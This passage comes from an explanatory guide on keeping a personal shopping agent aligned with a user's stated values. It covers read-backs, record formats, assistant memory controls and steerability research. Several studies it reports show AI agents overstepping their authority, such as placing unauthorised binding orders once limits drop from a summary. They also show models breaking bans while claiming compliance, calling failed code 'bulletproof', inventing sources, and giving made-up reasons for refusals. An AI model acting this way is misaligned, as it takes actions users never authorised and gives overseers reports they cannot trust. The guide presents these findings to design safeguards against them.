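| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants liked the answers based on their chats because they included personal details, such as a fear of heights that one participant had mentioned. Participants were also sensitive to tone. One said the answers sounded like her but not quite like a person, because they were "too calculated". The single rating covered both an answer's content and its tone, so a high score could reflect a familiar way of talking rather than the right values.

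The random answers scored close to the middle of the scale, partly because some participants found them pleasant and general enough to suit anyone. If Maya's agent told her that she cares about quality and value for money, she would probably agree, whatever it had understood. Designers can test a read-back by showing users one written for somebody else and seeing whether they reject it.

In the explanation stage, the model filled in the Schwartz questionnaire on each participant's behalf and explained its answers. It matched the participant's own answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guessing among the six answers would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. The model did better than chance, but its score on any particular value was far too unreliable to trust. It tended to overestimate how much people valued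 independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power.

Participants also compared two unlabelled charts, one from their own answers and one from the model's. Fifteen preferred their own and five the model's. Preferring the model's chart wasn't always a mistake, because one of the five had misread some of the questions and another thought she had stuck to middling answers out of cultural habit.

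People most readily rejected conclusions drawn from thin evidence. The model inferred that wealth mattered little to one participant, partly because he had mentioned a good, cheap kebab, and he found this inference "super forced". Others objected to claims they thought were too strong. One participant liked provoking interesting reactions from the chatbot, and the model rated his desire for power over other people at 5 out of 6, while he had rated it at 2.

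Some explanations persuaded people more than the evidence justified. One participant had given his country's security 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2, explaining that he never thought about it, but it had inferred this only because the subject had never come up in the chats. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Its fluency had led him to doubt his own answer.

A user's agreement is weaker evidence once the agent has argued for its interpretation. If the agent wants to know how Maya ranks price against animal welfare, it should ask her before showing its own estimate. Yun and colleagues suggest prompts like this, along with reasons for and against each conclusion and links to the messages behind it. They didn't test whether these help people resist a wrong explanation.

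By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This result reflects their impressions, as Yun and colleagues stress, and it comes from a small group of young people. People's ratings of the chatbot's summaries in the Delft experiment have the same limitation.

In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) revisit the study through phenomenology, which examines how things appear in a person's own experience. Borrowing a participant's image of a "third-person mirror", they present alignment as two-way. The system describes the person, who accepts, revises or rejects the description and may come to see herself differently. They also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which the memory and personal attention that make an agent feel helpful become means of persuasion. Three of the five authors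 also wrote the original study, so the paper is an interpretation of its results, not independent support for them. If that interpretation is right, designers can't treat a low rate of corrections as proof that the read-backs are accurate, because users may accept them only because they are convincing.

### Disagreement that neither side can see

Read-backs work when the user notices something wrong, but sometimes both sides believe they agree when they don't. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which uses "alignment" to mean agreement between the people in a conversation, gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system called Lua-Torch. Asking "Are we agreed?" would not have helped, because both would have said yes.

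Liu and colleagues instead have a model read the conversation and write multiple-choice questions, which each person answers separately. If two people choose different options, they may disagree without having said so.

To measure how well models do this, the researchers needed conversations with known disagreements, so they had a language model write dialogues in which the disagreements were planted first and the speakers could not debate them openly. They scored nine models on 300 of these dialogues using F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the disagreements and asks few useless questions. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 32% when it listed the disagreements it suspected and 49.5% when it wrote questions. All nine models scored higher with questions.

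When the researchers also showed the models each speaker's private goals, assumptions and thoughts, GPT-5.4 rose to 84%, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 28% to 76%. Most of the information the models lacked wasn't in the conversation, so reading the transcript more carefully could recover only some of it. Maya's agent may therefore gain more from asking one more question than from using a better model.

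Only about a quarter of the planted disagreements were about the meaning of a term. The rest were about things like criteria, scope or procedure. For example, Maya and her agent could define "free-range" the same way and still disagree about whether her rule covers the chicken in a ready-made pie.

Synthetic dialogues may not resemble real ones, so the test on 18 real working meetings with 43 people is more persuasive. Qwen3-8B, specially trained for the task, uncovered an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed as genuine and previously unspoken, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. Some of these disagreements may not have existed during the meeting, since people can form an opinion when first asked about something. That hardly matters for planning the next step, because the participants still need to settle them.

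The researchers also tried the method on teams of AI agents working on shared problems. On one benchmark, teams solved 24.6% of the problems after an ordinary discussion and 26.2% when told to reconsider whether they still disagreed. With questions from the trained model, they solved 35.4%.

The method Liu and colleagues used is easy to adapt to a user and her own agent, although they didn't test this. The agent picks a case that the conversation left open, records what it would do and then asks Maya, "If free-range eggs are sold out, should I buy barn eggs, pay more for organic, or leave eggs out?" It has to record its own answer before it sees hers so that there is something to compare. Suppose it had planned to buy barn eggs and she chooses to leave eggs out. She could have approved an accurate summary of her 5-euro rule without either of them discovering this difference.

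A few such questions can't cover every case, so some misunderstandings will affect what the agent puts in the basket. They show up in the logs when Maya confirms a read-back and then changes the order it described. If she does this often, the agent should show her the products it intends to buy or ask about the case she keeps correcting, instead of asking "Is that right?" again.

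## Recording and revising what was agreed

Once Maya has confirmed her rule about eggs and meat, the agent has to write it down in a form that will still make sense in six months. Maya has to be able to find and read the record to correct it, and it has to include everything the agent needs to apply the rule.

### Four forms of record

The agent could keep the whole transcript, write a short plain-language profile, list the user's rules, or build a graph of separate facts and the links between them.

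| Form | What it might hold for Maya | What it keeps | What it loses or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every message she has written about eggs | Her exact words and the situation | It grows long, and outdated remarks sit beside current ones |
| Profile | "Cares about animal welfare but watches her budget" | The gist | The 5 euros, and the restriction to eggs and meat |
| List of rules | "Higher-welfare eggs and meat, up to 5 euros extra per order" | Conditions she can edit line by line | Her reasons, unless the agent adds them |
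| Graph | Rule – covers – eggs; rule – has limit – 5 euros; rule – serves – outdoor access | Links that software can search and trace | It is hard to read, and software must extract every fact correctly |

Blair and colleagues' reflective dialogue system used the transcript as its record, so a language model had to reinterpret old remarks for every decision. A profile takes seconds to read, but the agent can't tell from "watches her budget" whether 4 euros extra is acceptable. The rule specifies that, but without Maya's reason, the agent can't tell whether to prefer outdoor access or organic feed when no product in the shop has both.

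A list of rules therefore seems to be the best main record for an agent like hers, as long as each rule is kept with her original sentence and her reason for it. This advice is based on what each form of record preserves, and no trial supports the combination as a whole.

### From a conversation to a graph

Chen's diabetes prototype turns a user's replies into three-part statements called triples, stores them in a user graph and draws on that graph to give advice. When a user called Pedro says "I love walking", the software stores Pedro – like – walking. The user graph also holds blood sugar readings, values, family support, appointments and the doctor's advice. A separate graph holds medical knowledge, which medical professionals help keep current. The reasoning module first picks a type of help, such as more exercise, on medical grounds, and then picks an activity that fits the user's preferences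 and circumstances. In Chen's design, the module could also ask for more information, resolve conflicting facts or withhold advice until it has more data.

Pedro's triple already weakens "love" to "like", and Maya's rule would lose more, because one triple can't hold an amount, a period and two kinds of product. The prototype combines triples into labelled bundles called named graphs, which can also represent the context of a remark. Named graphs preserve more, but people can hardly read them. The dissertation's cover shows a user profile in this kind of code, with a "lapseProbability" of 0.89 for a cluster of social obstacles, and few users could tell whether that number was wrong.

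Chen and her co-developers demonstrated the prototype at a 2024 conference, where visitors could talk to it and watch the graph change. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together. Chen reports no figures on how often the extraction was correct, whether the advice suited anyone, or whether users could repair the graph. She leaves evaluation to future work, starting with simulated users.

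### How well people read the record

In a separate experiment, Chen examined how well people understand information that an agent has collected about someone else. Her 94 participants, recruited on Prolific, read about eight people who had failed to keep to a health goal, such as someone who worked late and was too tired to exercise. Each participant saw all eight cases in one of three formats. Some read the original dialogue, which was about 125 or 250 words long. Others read a list that sorted the person's reasons under headings such as "mental state" and "work-related constraints". The rest used the 360° tool, a circle of icons that showed the same sentences as the list when clicked.

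After each case, participants answered one question about the person's reasons and another about what the person would probably do in a similar situation. Each question had three possible answers. The table averages the published results for short and long cases, and the times cover correct answers only.

| Measure | Dialogue | List | Interactive circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about the reasons | 97% | 93% | 91% |
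| Correct about future behaviour | 54% | 56% | 54% |
| Time for the question about reasons | 59 seconds | 40 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Time for the question about the future | 21 seconds | 19 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Perceived usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.63 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| Perceived ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.77 | 5.88 | 6.19 |

People who read the dialogue made the fewest mistakes about the reasons, but people who read the list needed about a third less time. People rated the circle reliably higher than the dialogue on usefulness and ease of use, even though its readers made more mistakes, so high ratings don't prove that people have understood a record.

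No format helped people predict what someone would do next, and guessing would have been right a third of the time. Chen reports that longer cases led to better predictions, and her accuracy table shows this, but her table of response times lists more correct predictions for the short cases (223 against 176). One table probably has its columns reversed, so it is unclear whether the extra detail helped.

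Participants who had used the list or the circle also saw the original dialogues and could say which they preferred. Of those who had used the list, 62.5% preferred the dialogue, often because they wanted the full context, while 61% of those who had used the circle preferred the circle. The list and the circle contained the same sentences, so layout alone may affect how complete a record feels.

All the participants read about strangers while imagining that they were coaches. Maya, by contrast, already knows her own reasons and has to spot what is wrong or missing in her record. Chen's team wrote the dialogues and summaries and did not plant errors in them, so the experiment can't show which format would help her do that. Participants who rated their knowledge of healthy living higher made more mistakes about the strangers' reasons, and Chen suspects overconfidence. Similar overconfidence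 might lead users to skim their own records, though this is a guess.

Chen suggests showing patients what the agent has collected, which might improve transparency and trust, but she did not test this. Until someone does, a short list with the original words one tap away seems a reasonable compromise. It preserves most of the time savings and lets the user check the context of any line that looks odd.

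### Maya's entry in full

After a read-back, the agent could store Maya's rule like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Choose higher-welfare eggs and meat if this adds no more than 5 euros to the whole order |
| Her words | "I'll pay up to 5 euros more per order for better eggs and meat" |
| Reason | She wants the animals to have been outside |
| Date | 3 November 2026 |
| Scope | All weekly orders until she changes it; eggs and meat only |
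| Confirmed | The amount, the products and the reason |
| Inferred | The rule also covers the chicken in ready-made pies |
| Exceptions | None |
| Review when | She overrides the rule in two orders running, prices push the usual choice above 5 euros, or a year has passed |

The entry separates what Maya confirmed from what the agent inferred, because the agent can act on the 5 euros without asking again but should ask about pies the first time she orders one. If the record mixed them, by spring a guess about pies would look as certain as what she had confirmed.

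Maya's reason has its own field because a rule can become outdated while the reason stays the same. If she gives up meat, the agent has to rewrite the rule, but it still has her reason for choosing certain eggs. Most conditions for a review are events, because a change in her life or in the shop's prices is more likely to make the rule obsolete than another month passing.

### Exceptions, replacements and expiry

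In December the shop has only barn-reared turkeys, and Maya accepts one. The agent should add an exception for that order and let it expire when the order arrives. If it changed the rule to "barn-reared is acceptable", she would get barn-reared chicken in January.

If Maya later raises her limit from 5 to 8 euros, the agent should give the old rule an end date and start a new one. If both stay active, the software may retrieve either, and she will see her limit jump between the two amounts for no apparent reason. Keeping the old rule lets her undo the change and lets the agent explain an earlier order.

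Some instructions should lapse at a time that isn't known in advance. "Nothing extra until I've paid for the car" depends on an event the agent can't see, so the agent can store the condition and ask after a month whether it still applies. Unconfirmed guesses can expire if they never come up. The agent should ask before dropping a confirmed value, because Maya would otherwise believe the agent still followed it.

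A new request that conflicts with an old value is harder to handle. If Maya writes "cheapest chicken this week", the agent should buy the cheapest chicken and leave her standing rule unchanged. If she writes only "get the cheapest chicken", she could mean this week or from now on, so the agent should follow the request for this order and ask once which she meant.

If Maya doesn't answer, the agent should assume her request applies only to this week. If that is wrong, she has to repeat herself next week, whereas if the agent wrongly changes the standing rule, she may receive the wrong chicken for months before she notices. For "no nuts, please", the agent should assume a standing rule, because treating an allergy as a one-week preference could hurt someone.

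These are design judgments that nobody has compared in a trial, but their failures should be easy to find in the logs. Users repeat an instruction that the agent stored too narrowly, or undo changes they didn't ask for because the agent stored an exception too broadly.

### How a one-off trade-off becomes a default

A record can be wrong even when the agent understood the user correctly. In an example from Long and Chilton, a user accepts a longer journey to the airport to save 100 dollars, and the agent saves this choice as a default without noting that it applied only to that trip. Each later acceptance then looks like further support for the rule, even when a short journey has become more important to the user than the money. Long and Chilton draw here on a sociological theory in which rules shape what people do and people maintain the rules by acting on them.

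Some invented numbers show how little these acceptances prove. Suppose it is equally likely that the trade-off still suits the user and that it no longer does. A user it suits accepts the suggestion 95% of the time, and a user it no longer suits still accepts it 80% of the time, out of convenience. After each acceptance:

new odds = old odds × (0.95 / 0.80)

Five acceptances multiply the odds by about 2.4, which raises the probability that the rule still fits from 50% to 70%. Suppose the agent instead asks directly whether to keep the trade-off, and 90% of the users it suits say yes, compared with 20% of the others. A single yes multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the probability to 82%. That yes is stronger evidence than the five acceptances, and the gap is larger if users accept the later suggestions out of habit.

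Long and Chilton propose asking, "Keep the $100 airport trade-off for future trips?" In a related case, the company's payment account is unavailable, and the user allows the agent to charge a personal card "this time". If that becomes routine, the user keeps lending money to the employer and claiming it back. The agent can offer to switch back once the company account works again. Long and Chilton don't report testing either prompt, but both are easy to add, and the agent needs to ask only when a temporary choice is about to be reused.

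### What the main assistants let users change

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users inspect and edit at least part of what their assistants remember.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in autumn 2026, describes two versions of the memory feature. The newer one keeps a summary that changes with the user's circumstances, and the older one keeps a list of separate memories. Users can type a correction or highlight the part that is wrong. Below a response, ChatGPT may show which chats, memories, files or emails it drew on. OpenAI warns that neither the summary nor this list of sources is complete, so Maya could find nothing wrong in her summary and still get eggs because of a detail it doesn't show.

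Claude saves short files on separate topics as the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can read, edit or delete each file, or tell Claude in a chat what to change. Each project has its own memory, so if Maya set her egg rule in a project called "Household", the rule wouldn't carry over to chats outside that project.

Google began offering a similar feature for Gemini in November 2026. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a bulleted summary in which users can rewrite any line or tell Gemini to change it. Gemini also keeps a dated history of these edits. The feature is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, although Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account outside the United States.

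| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A summary, or a list of memories in the older version | Short files by topic | A bulleted summary by category |
| Turning memory off | Leaves past chats in place | Pausing keeps the memories; resetting deletes them | Stops new memories but keeps old ones |
| Removing a fact completely | Delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps | Delete the memory, and also the chat if Claude can search old chats | Delete the chats and disconnect any app that contains it |

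Maya's rule belongs in a setting that stores text she wrote herself. ChatGPT has custom instructions for this, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes an equivalent for Gemini, with examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Gemini usually adds a label when it has used such an instruction, though Google says the label sometimes appears by mistake. OpenAI has advised users to explicitly save anything ChatGPT should always remember, because details it picks up from past chats can change.

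None of these controls has all the fields in Maya's entry. Users can write "this month only" into a line of text, but the companies' pages describe no separate field for scope, no expiry date and no mark distinguishing a confirmed rule from a guess. An agent's designer would have to add these features.

### What users know about their records

ChatGPT created 96% of the 2,050 memories examined in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) without an explicit request from the user. Only 84 followed a request to remember, change or forget something. The memories came from 80 users in the United States and Europe who had used their legal right to obtain their data and then donated it. The study identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so it probably missed some that people had worded differently, but hardly enough to make requested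 memories the majority.

About 84% of the memories were based directly on what the user had said. That is fairly accurate for automatic notes, but in a list of 50 memories, about eight would lack that basis, and the user couldn't tell from the list which eight. The data come from the older system of separate memories, and the newer summary may do better or worse.

People also differ in what they think memory is. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study about ChatGPT, found that some users thought of its memory as a temporary store for the current conversation. Others saw it as an extension of the model's training data or as something that actively processes information, and some said they didn't understand it. Users who think memory ends with the chat have no reason to look for a settings page, and those who think it is training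 data may assume they can't change it.

It is still unclear how often users correct their records. Interviews can't show how common each belief is, and Dash and colleagues counted who started each memory, not who later opened or edited the list. Designers therefore shouldn't rely on users visiting the settings to make corrections. The agent should show users an entry when it saves the entry or first uses it.

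### Sensitive inferences, sharing and deletion

A record of someone's values can reveal more about them than the purchases it is based on. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the memories, and specially protected data, such as health information, in 7%. More than half of the participants (54%) had at least one memory containing specially protected data. About half of all memories described someone's psychology, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time on the legal categories, so the percentages are approximate.

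According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive data unless the user asked. OpenAI now says that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Anthropic keeps topics such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in, and then displays a notice each time Claude saves information about them. Anthropic also lists information that Claude never saves, including government ID numbers and immigration status.

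For groceries, the agent can often store the rule without the reason. "No pork" is enough to fill a basket without recording a religion. The rule still hints at the reason, though, and an agent that doesn't have the reason may not exclude gelatine too. Maya should be able to choose between the more useful entry and the more private one. Dash and colleagues also tested a tool that rewords a question to reveal less before the user sends it. More than 94% of the reworded questions prevented the sensitive inference while keeping the meaning close to the original.

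Sharing calls for the same restraint. The healthcare experts Chen consulted wanted short summaries tailored to each profession, so a family doctor would see mainly what affects medical decisions. They also insisted that patients know what the agent collects, why, and how others will use it. Maya's partner may need her egg rule to place an order, but not the conversation that led to the rule. The shop needs only the order.

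At work, a user may have less privacy than the settings page suggests. Anthropic says that the owners of a company account can't view or edit a member's memories, but adds on the same page that administrators can export them.

Deletion fails most often because the same fact exists in several places. In ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button reduces future mentions but doesn't delete the source, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Google explains that Gemini users need to both disconnect the app a fact came from and delete the old chats that contain it, because either step alone leaves a copy in the other place. OKdiario's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA* reports that, according to Google's help pages, telling Gemini to forget something doesn't always fully work.

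Conclusions the agent drew from a fact can also remain after the fact is deleted. If Maya deletes a remark about her diabetes but the agent keeps "avoid sugary drinks", anyone who reads the record can still guess that she has diabetes. Each inferred entry should point to its source, so that the agent can find everything that depended on a deleted remark and ask the user whether to keep it. A designer can test this by adding an invented allergy, deleting it with the control that users see, and checking whether the next basket still avoids the food.

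## Making the agent keep to what was agreed

Maya's agent can recite her egg rule perfectly and still order eggs from caged hens. Asking the agent for the rule tests whether it understands it, so Maya has to check the basket to see whether the agent obeys.

An agent can do what its rules require and still do something they forbid in the same response. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had language models read and acknowledge eight formatting rules early in a simulated debugging session. At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 still put the required incident number in every response, but 63% of those responses also contained bullet points, which the rules banned.

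### Measuring steerability

Steerability is how far an agent's behaviour changes in the way the user asked, without unwanted changes elsewhere. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure it as a distance. They score a text from 0 to 1 on attributes such as formality and length, so the original text, the version the user wants and the version the model writes are three points in the same space. The steering error is the distance between the last two, and it has two components:

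miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

side effects = error at right angles to that direction / size of the actual change

Suppose Maya wants the higher-welfare share of her eggs and meat to rise by 0.5 and everything else to stay the same. The agent raises that share by 0.4 but also raises the organic share of her other groceries by 0.3. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The actual change has a length of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A designer who checked only the eggs and meat would see the 0.1 shortfall but miss the larger error, the 0.3 rise in the organic share.

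Chang and colleagues gave models 2,048 requests to rewrite a text, such as making it more formal and slightly shorter. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but side effects remained large. The best model in the Llama family had a median side-effect score of about 0.72. Rewording the prompt, including telling the model to change nothing else, didn't solve the problem. Generating many versions and keeping the best one worked but took a lot of computation. The newest models they tested were from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 generation, so the scores are out of date, but a designer can still apply the method to baskets.

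More recent models differ in how they respond to steering. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared six models from different companies on 300 pairs of requests, where only one request in each pair included a steering instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 resisted some explicit instructions to suppress something, while the other four never did. A designer should therefore repeat the tests whenever the agent's model changes.

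### Following a request that changes

Users add details, change their minds and move on to related tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, an earlier benchmark, spread the details of one request over several turns. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) added revisions and task switches in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They took problems with checkable answers and invented a conversation leading up to each one. In the main test, the simulated user added details twice, revised details twice and switched tasks twice, in up to seven turns. The final request was always the original problem, so the original answer key still worked.

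The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two of the nine models when the whole request came at once and when it changed during the conversation.

| Task | GPT 5.5, all at once | GPT 5.5, changing | Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at once | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 | 80.5 | 98.0 | 82.0 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Web research | 65.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 | 40.0 |
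| Software repair | 86.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

All nine models lost 16 to 22 percentage points on mathematics that they could otherwise do almost perfectly. Three models scored zero on software repair with changing requests, but those zeros partly reflect the test's limit on tool calls, which several agents, including GPT 5.1, had used up.

Revisions alone reduced accuracy only slightly. GPT 5.5 still solved 97% of the mathematics problems after two revisions, compared with 87.5% after two changes of task. Maya's agent should therefore handle it fairly well when she raises her limit from 5 to 8 euros. It is more likely to make mistakes when she plans a dinner party and then asks for the weekly order, because it has to carry over some details and drop others.

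Tack and colleagues also separated losing track of a request from failing to act on it. In tests of GPT 5.5 on database queries, they restated everything the user currently wanted at every turn. After changes of task, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came all at once. Losing track accounted for about 10 of the 15 lost points, and the other 5 remained even when the model had the right request. With only 100 questions, the 5-point gap could be partly chance, but accuracy with restating stayed below 80% in every scenario.

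### What long conversations do to preferences and bans

PrefEval, an early benchmark for following preferences, tested one preference at a time. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used long chat histories built for 100 invented people. Seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were asked for advice that depended on something the person had revealed. Scores fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens (word fragments). They were also lower when people had only hinted at a preference, which is a good reason to store Maya's rule as an explicit sentence.

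When the conversation history was short enough for the model to handle, a one-line reminder to consider the user's preferences helped about as much as retrieving the relevant passages. With longer histories, retrieval worked better. Another language model graded the answers, and each result comes from a single run.

*BenchPreS* (2026) found that models also wrongly applied stored preferences in up to 86% of cases where those preferences didn't suit the situation. A general reminder to use what the agent remembers may therefore fix forgotten preferences but make the agent apply others too broadly. For example, if the reminder says only that Maya cares about animal welfare, the agent may start replacing her cheese.

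Bans seem to lose their effect sooner than requirements do. In Gamage's test, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. The same pattern appeared in three of the four models for which Gamage tracked individual rules, and Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected. The amount of text in the context predicted failures, while the number of turns hardly mattered. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance. All eight rules concerned formatting, so a ban on caged eggs might hold up better or worse.

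A ban can also disappear from the context when software summarises a long session to save space. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that bans are easy to lose because a summary naturally covers what the agent has done and has left to do, and can seem complete without mentioning what the agent must not do. They tested five models on legitimate tasks that the agent could always finish without breaking a rule. The table shows how often agents overstepped their authority in the first six settings, which included email and software releases.

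| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

In ten further settings, agents overstepped in 62% of runs without the limits and in none with them. In one of these settings, procurement, agents without the limits placed an unauthorised binding order in 80% of runs. Summarising did not in itself cause violations. In four settings, agents committed no violations when the summary kept the limits, but did so in 87% of runs when it omitted them. Because the researchers removed the limits deliberately, these figures do not show how often ordinary summaries drop them.

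### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | What happens to Maya | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | A summary keeps the shopping list and drops the 5 euros | Software restates the rule just before the agent orders |
| Conflicting instructions | "Cheapest chicken this week" clashes with her standing rule | Check the plan against the dates and scope in the record, and ask if they don't settle it |
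| Over-broad application | The agent buys organic crisps because she pays extra for eggs | Check that the rule covers each product the agent applies it to |
| Side effects | The right eggs arrive, but her usual bread has changed | Compare the basket with the last one she approved and flag changes she didn't ask for |

The restated rule should match the stored record word for word and include its scope: "Eggs and meat only: higher welfare, at most 5 euros extra for the whole order." Software should insert it, because an agent that has lost the rule can't remind itself of it. Tack's, Guo's and Gamage's experiments all support restating the rule, and they used quite different tasks, so it is the best-supported remedy in the table.

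The plan needs a reviewer, either ordinary software or a second model, to check the proposed basket against the record before the agent pays. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested 30 combinations of model and settings as reviewers of an agent's actions in 106 scenarios. More reasoning improved some weak reviewers but made no difference to others or made them worse, and some small models were better calibrated than larger ones from the same family. The benchmark didn't test whether the differences between individual models were statistically significant. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that the largest model is the best reviewer, and should try several on baskets with known errors.

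### Hard limits in software

Keeping the rule where the agent can see it may not be enough. In the first experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents broke limits they could see in 9.3% of the runs where they had the chance. The later experiment found no such violations in 250 runs, but that doesn't rule out a true rate of about 1%. That rate would be tolerable when little is at stake, but not when the agent has access to a bank account.

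For limits that matter, a separate program can check each order before the agent is able to pay. The program calculates how much each egg or meat product costs above the standard version and adds up the differences. If the eggs cost 1.50 euros extra, the chicken 3.00 and the mince 1.00, the total is 5.50, which is over the limit. The program then blocks the order, however persuasive the agent's reasons for exceeding the limit are, and the agent has to change the order or ask Maya for an exception.

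This works only if the agent has no way around the program. The program, not the agent, should hold the payment details, because an agent that finds a card saved on the shop's website can pay with that instead. Maya should be able to change the limit on a settings page that the agent can't edit.

Software can enforce limits on amounts, shops, product categories and delivery dates. It can enforce a list of accepted welfare labels if the shop's data includes them, but it can't decide whether an unfamiliar label counts as "better". A hard spending limit would also block Maya's Christmas turkey for being 40 cents over, so she needs a quick way to approve a single exception. A designer can test a limit by telling the agent to place a forbidden order and checking that the payment fails. If the software blocks the same product every week, either the limit no longer suits Maya or the agent is misreading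 it.

### Reporting results so that a breach is visible

A message such as "Your flight is confirmed" shows that the task is finished but not whether the agent kept to the agreement. Long and Chilton propose a report that compares the result with what the user asked for, for example by showing that the flight costs 350 dollars and arrives at 12:30, 30 minutes after the deadline. Buttons underneath let the user look for an earlier flight or see the cancellation terms. They base this on Donald Norman's work on interface design, which separates two difficulties that a useful report has to help with: judging what a system has done and getting it to do something else.

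For Maya, the report could begin: "Free-range eggs were sold out, so I ordered barn eggs, which your rule doesn't allow. You can change this until 8 p.m." The extra cost, "3.20 of your 5 euros", could come next, followed by the rest of the order. If the list of forty products came first, she might never read about the eggs.

In Gamage's results, the models kept producing the required text while breaking the bans, so an agent could still write "welfare rule applied" above a basket of caged eggs. Software should therefore fill in the products, labels and amounts from the shop's order data, and the model should write only the explanation. Long and Chilton give examples but no trial, and nobody has measured how many more breaches users would catch with such a report. If the report is failing, users will complain after delivery about things it never mentioned.

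### Saying that a request meets a provider limit

A provider limit, Maya's own rule and a broken web page can look the same to her, since in each case the eggs don't arrive. The message should make the cause clear, because she can do something different about each one.

| Reason | What the agent could write | What Maya can do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider limit | "I can't order from the farm shop. The supermarket that runs this service allows only its own products, and nothing you tell me here can change that." | Buy the eggs elsewhere |
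| Her own rule | "This would bring the extra cost to 6.20 euros, above your limit of 5. Allow it this once?" | Approve an exception |
| Technical fault | "The shop's website isn't responding. I haven't ordered anything." | Wait or try again |

The first message could also offer the nearest permitted option, such as the supermarket's own free-range eggs. It shouldn't comment on her reasons for asking, since people in the Delft focus groups easily felt judged.

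An agent can easily give the wrong reason for a refusal, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without knowing the cause. If a program blocked the request, that program should supply the reason. If the model declined and the agent can't tell why, it is better for the agent to say "I can't do this, and I don't know whether rewording would help" than to invent a policy.

Refusals can also be partial. In one part of Jalal-Kamali's test, GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld its reasoning on 99 of 100 requests, which none of the other five models did. An agent that does only part of a task should state which part it left out. This advice is based on what users need to know, not on a comparison of refusal messages. A poor refusal message shows up in the logs as a user rephrasing the same request several times in a row.

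### How users repair misalignment

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep diaries of misalignment for two weeks. In each entry, they recorded what they wanted, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. The participants then discussed what had been at stake and designed ways to respond, in four workshops of about three hours.

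At first, few of the problems looked like a clash of values. Models invented sources, and one called its code fixes "bulletproof" when they didn't work. A participant who asked broadly about movements against slavery received mostly American material. Another was planning research with people in mental distress and had decided not to involve anyone during a crisis. The model suggested that this decision went against her approach. Participants connected these problems with values such as research integrity or care for others only when discussing them.

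People mostly tried to fix problems by writing more. They rephrased the request, added examples, named authors or told the model to avoid certain terms, and one tried "a bit of angry wording". A few changed the set-up instead, for instance by starting a new chat so that earlier prompts wouldn't interfere. Participants with more technical experience were more willing to keep trying. One person spent longer prompting the model than it would have taken to draw the result by hand.

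Some users chose not to engage. One participant had no interest in learning prompting tricks. Others saw withdrawing as a decision based on their values, particularly those in a group that worked with vulnerable people and didn't want to hand over matters that called for human care. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that taking part in alignment should be optional and that users shouldn't become responsible for fixing systems they didn't build.

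People do similar things with companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2025), by Fan, Xiao and colleagues, examined how users deal with biased and discriminatory statements from these chatbots. As Arzberger and colleagues summarise, users confront the chatbot, reframe their prompts, disengage or find ways to cope emotionally. In both settings, it falls mainly to the user to notice the problem and find words that might fix it.

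Designers can easily mistake a user who has stopped relying on the agent for one who is satisfied with it. If Maya stops correcting the agent's egg choices, the agent may have learned what she wants, or she may be buying her eggs at the market. The agent could notice that her orders no longer include eggs and ask once whether to leave them out from now on. That would let her take back one task without abandoning the agent or explaining herself.

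### The case for controls beyond chat

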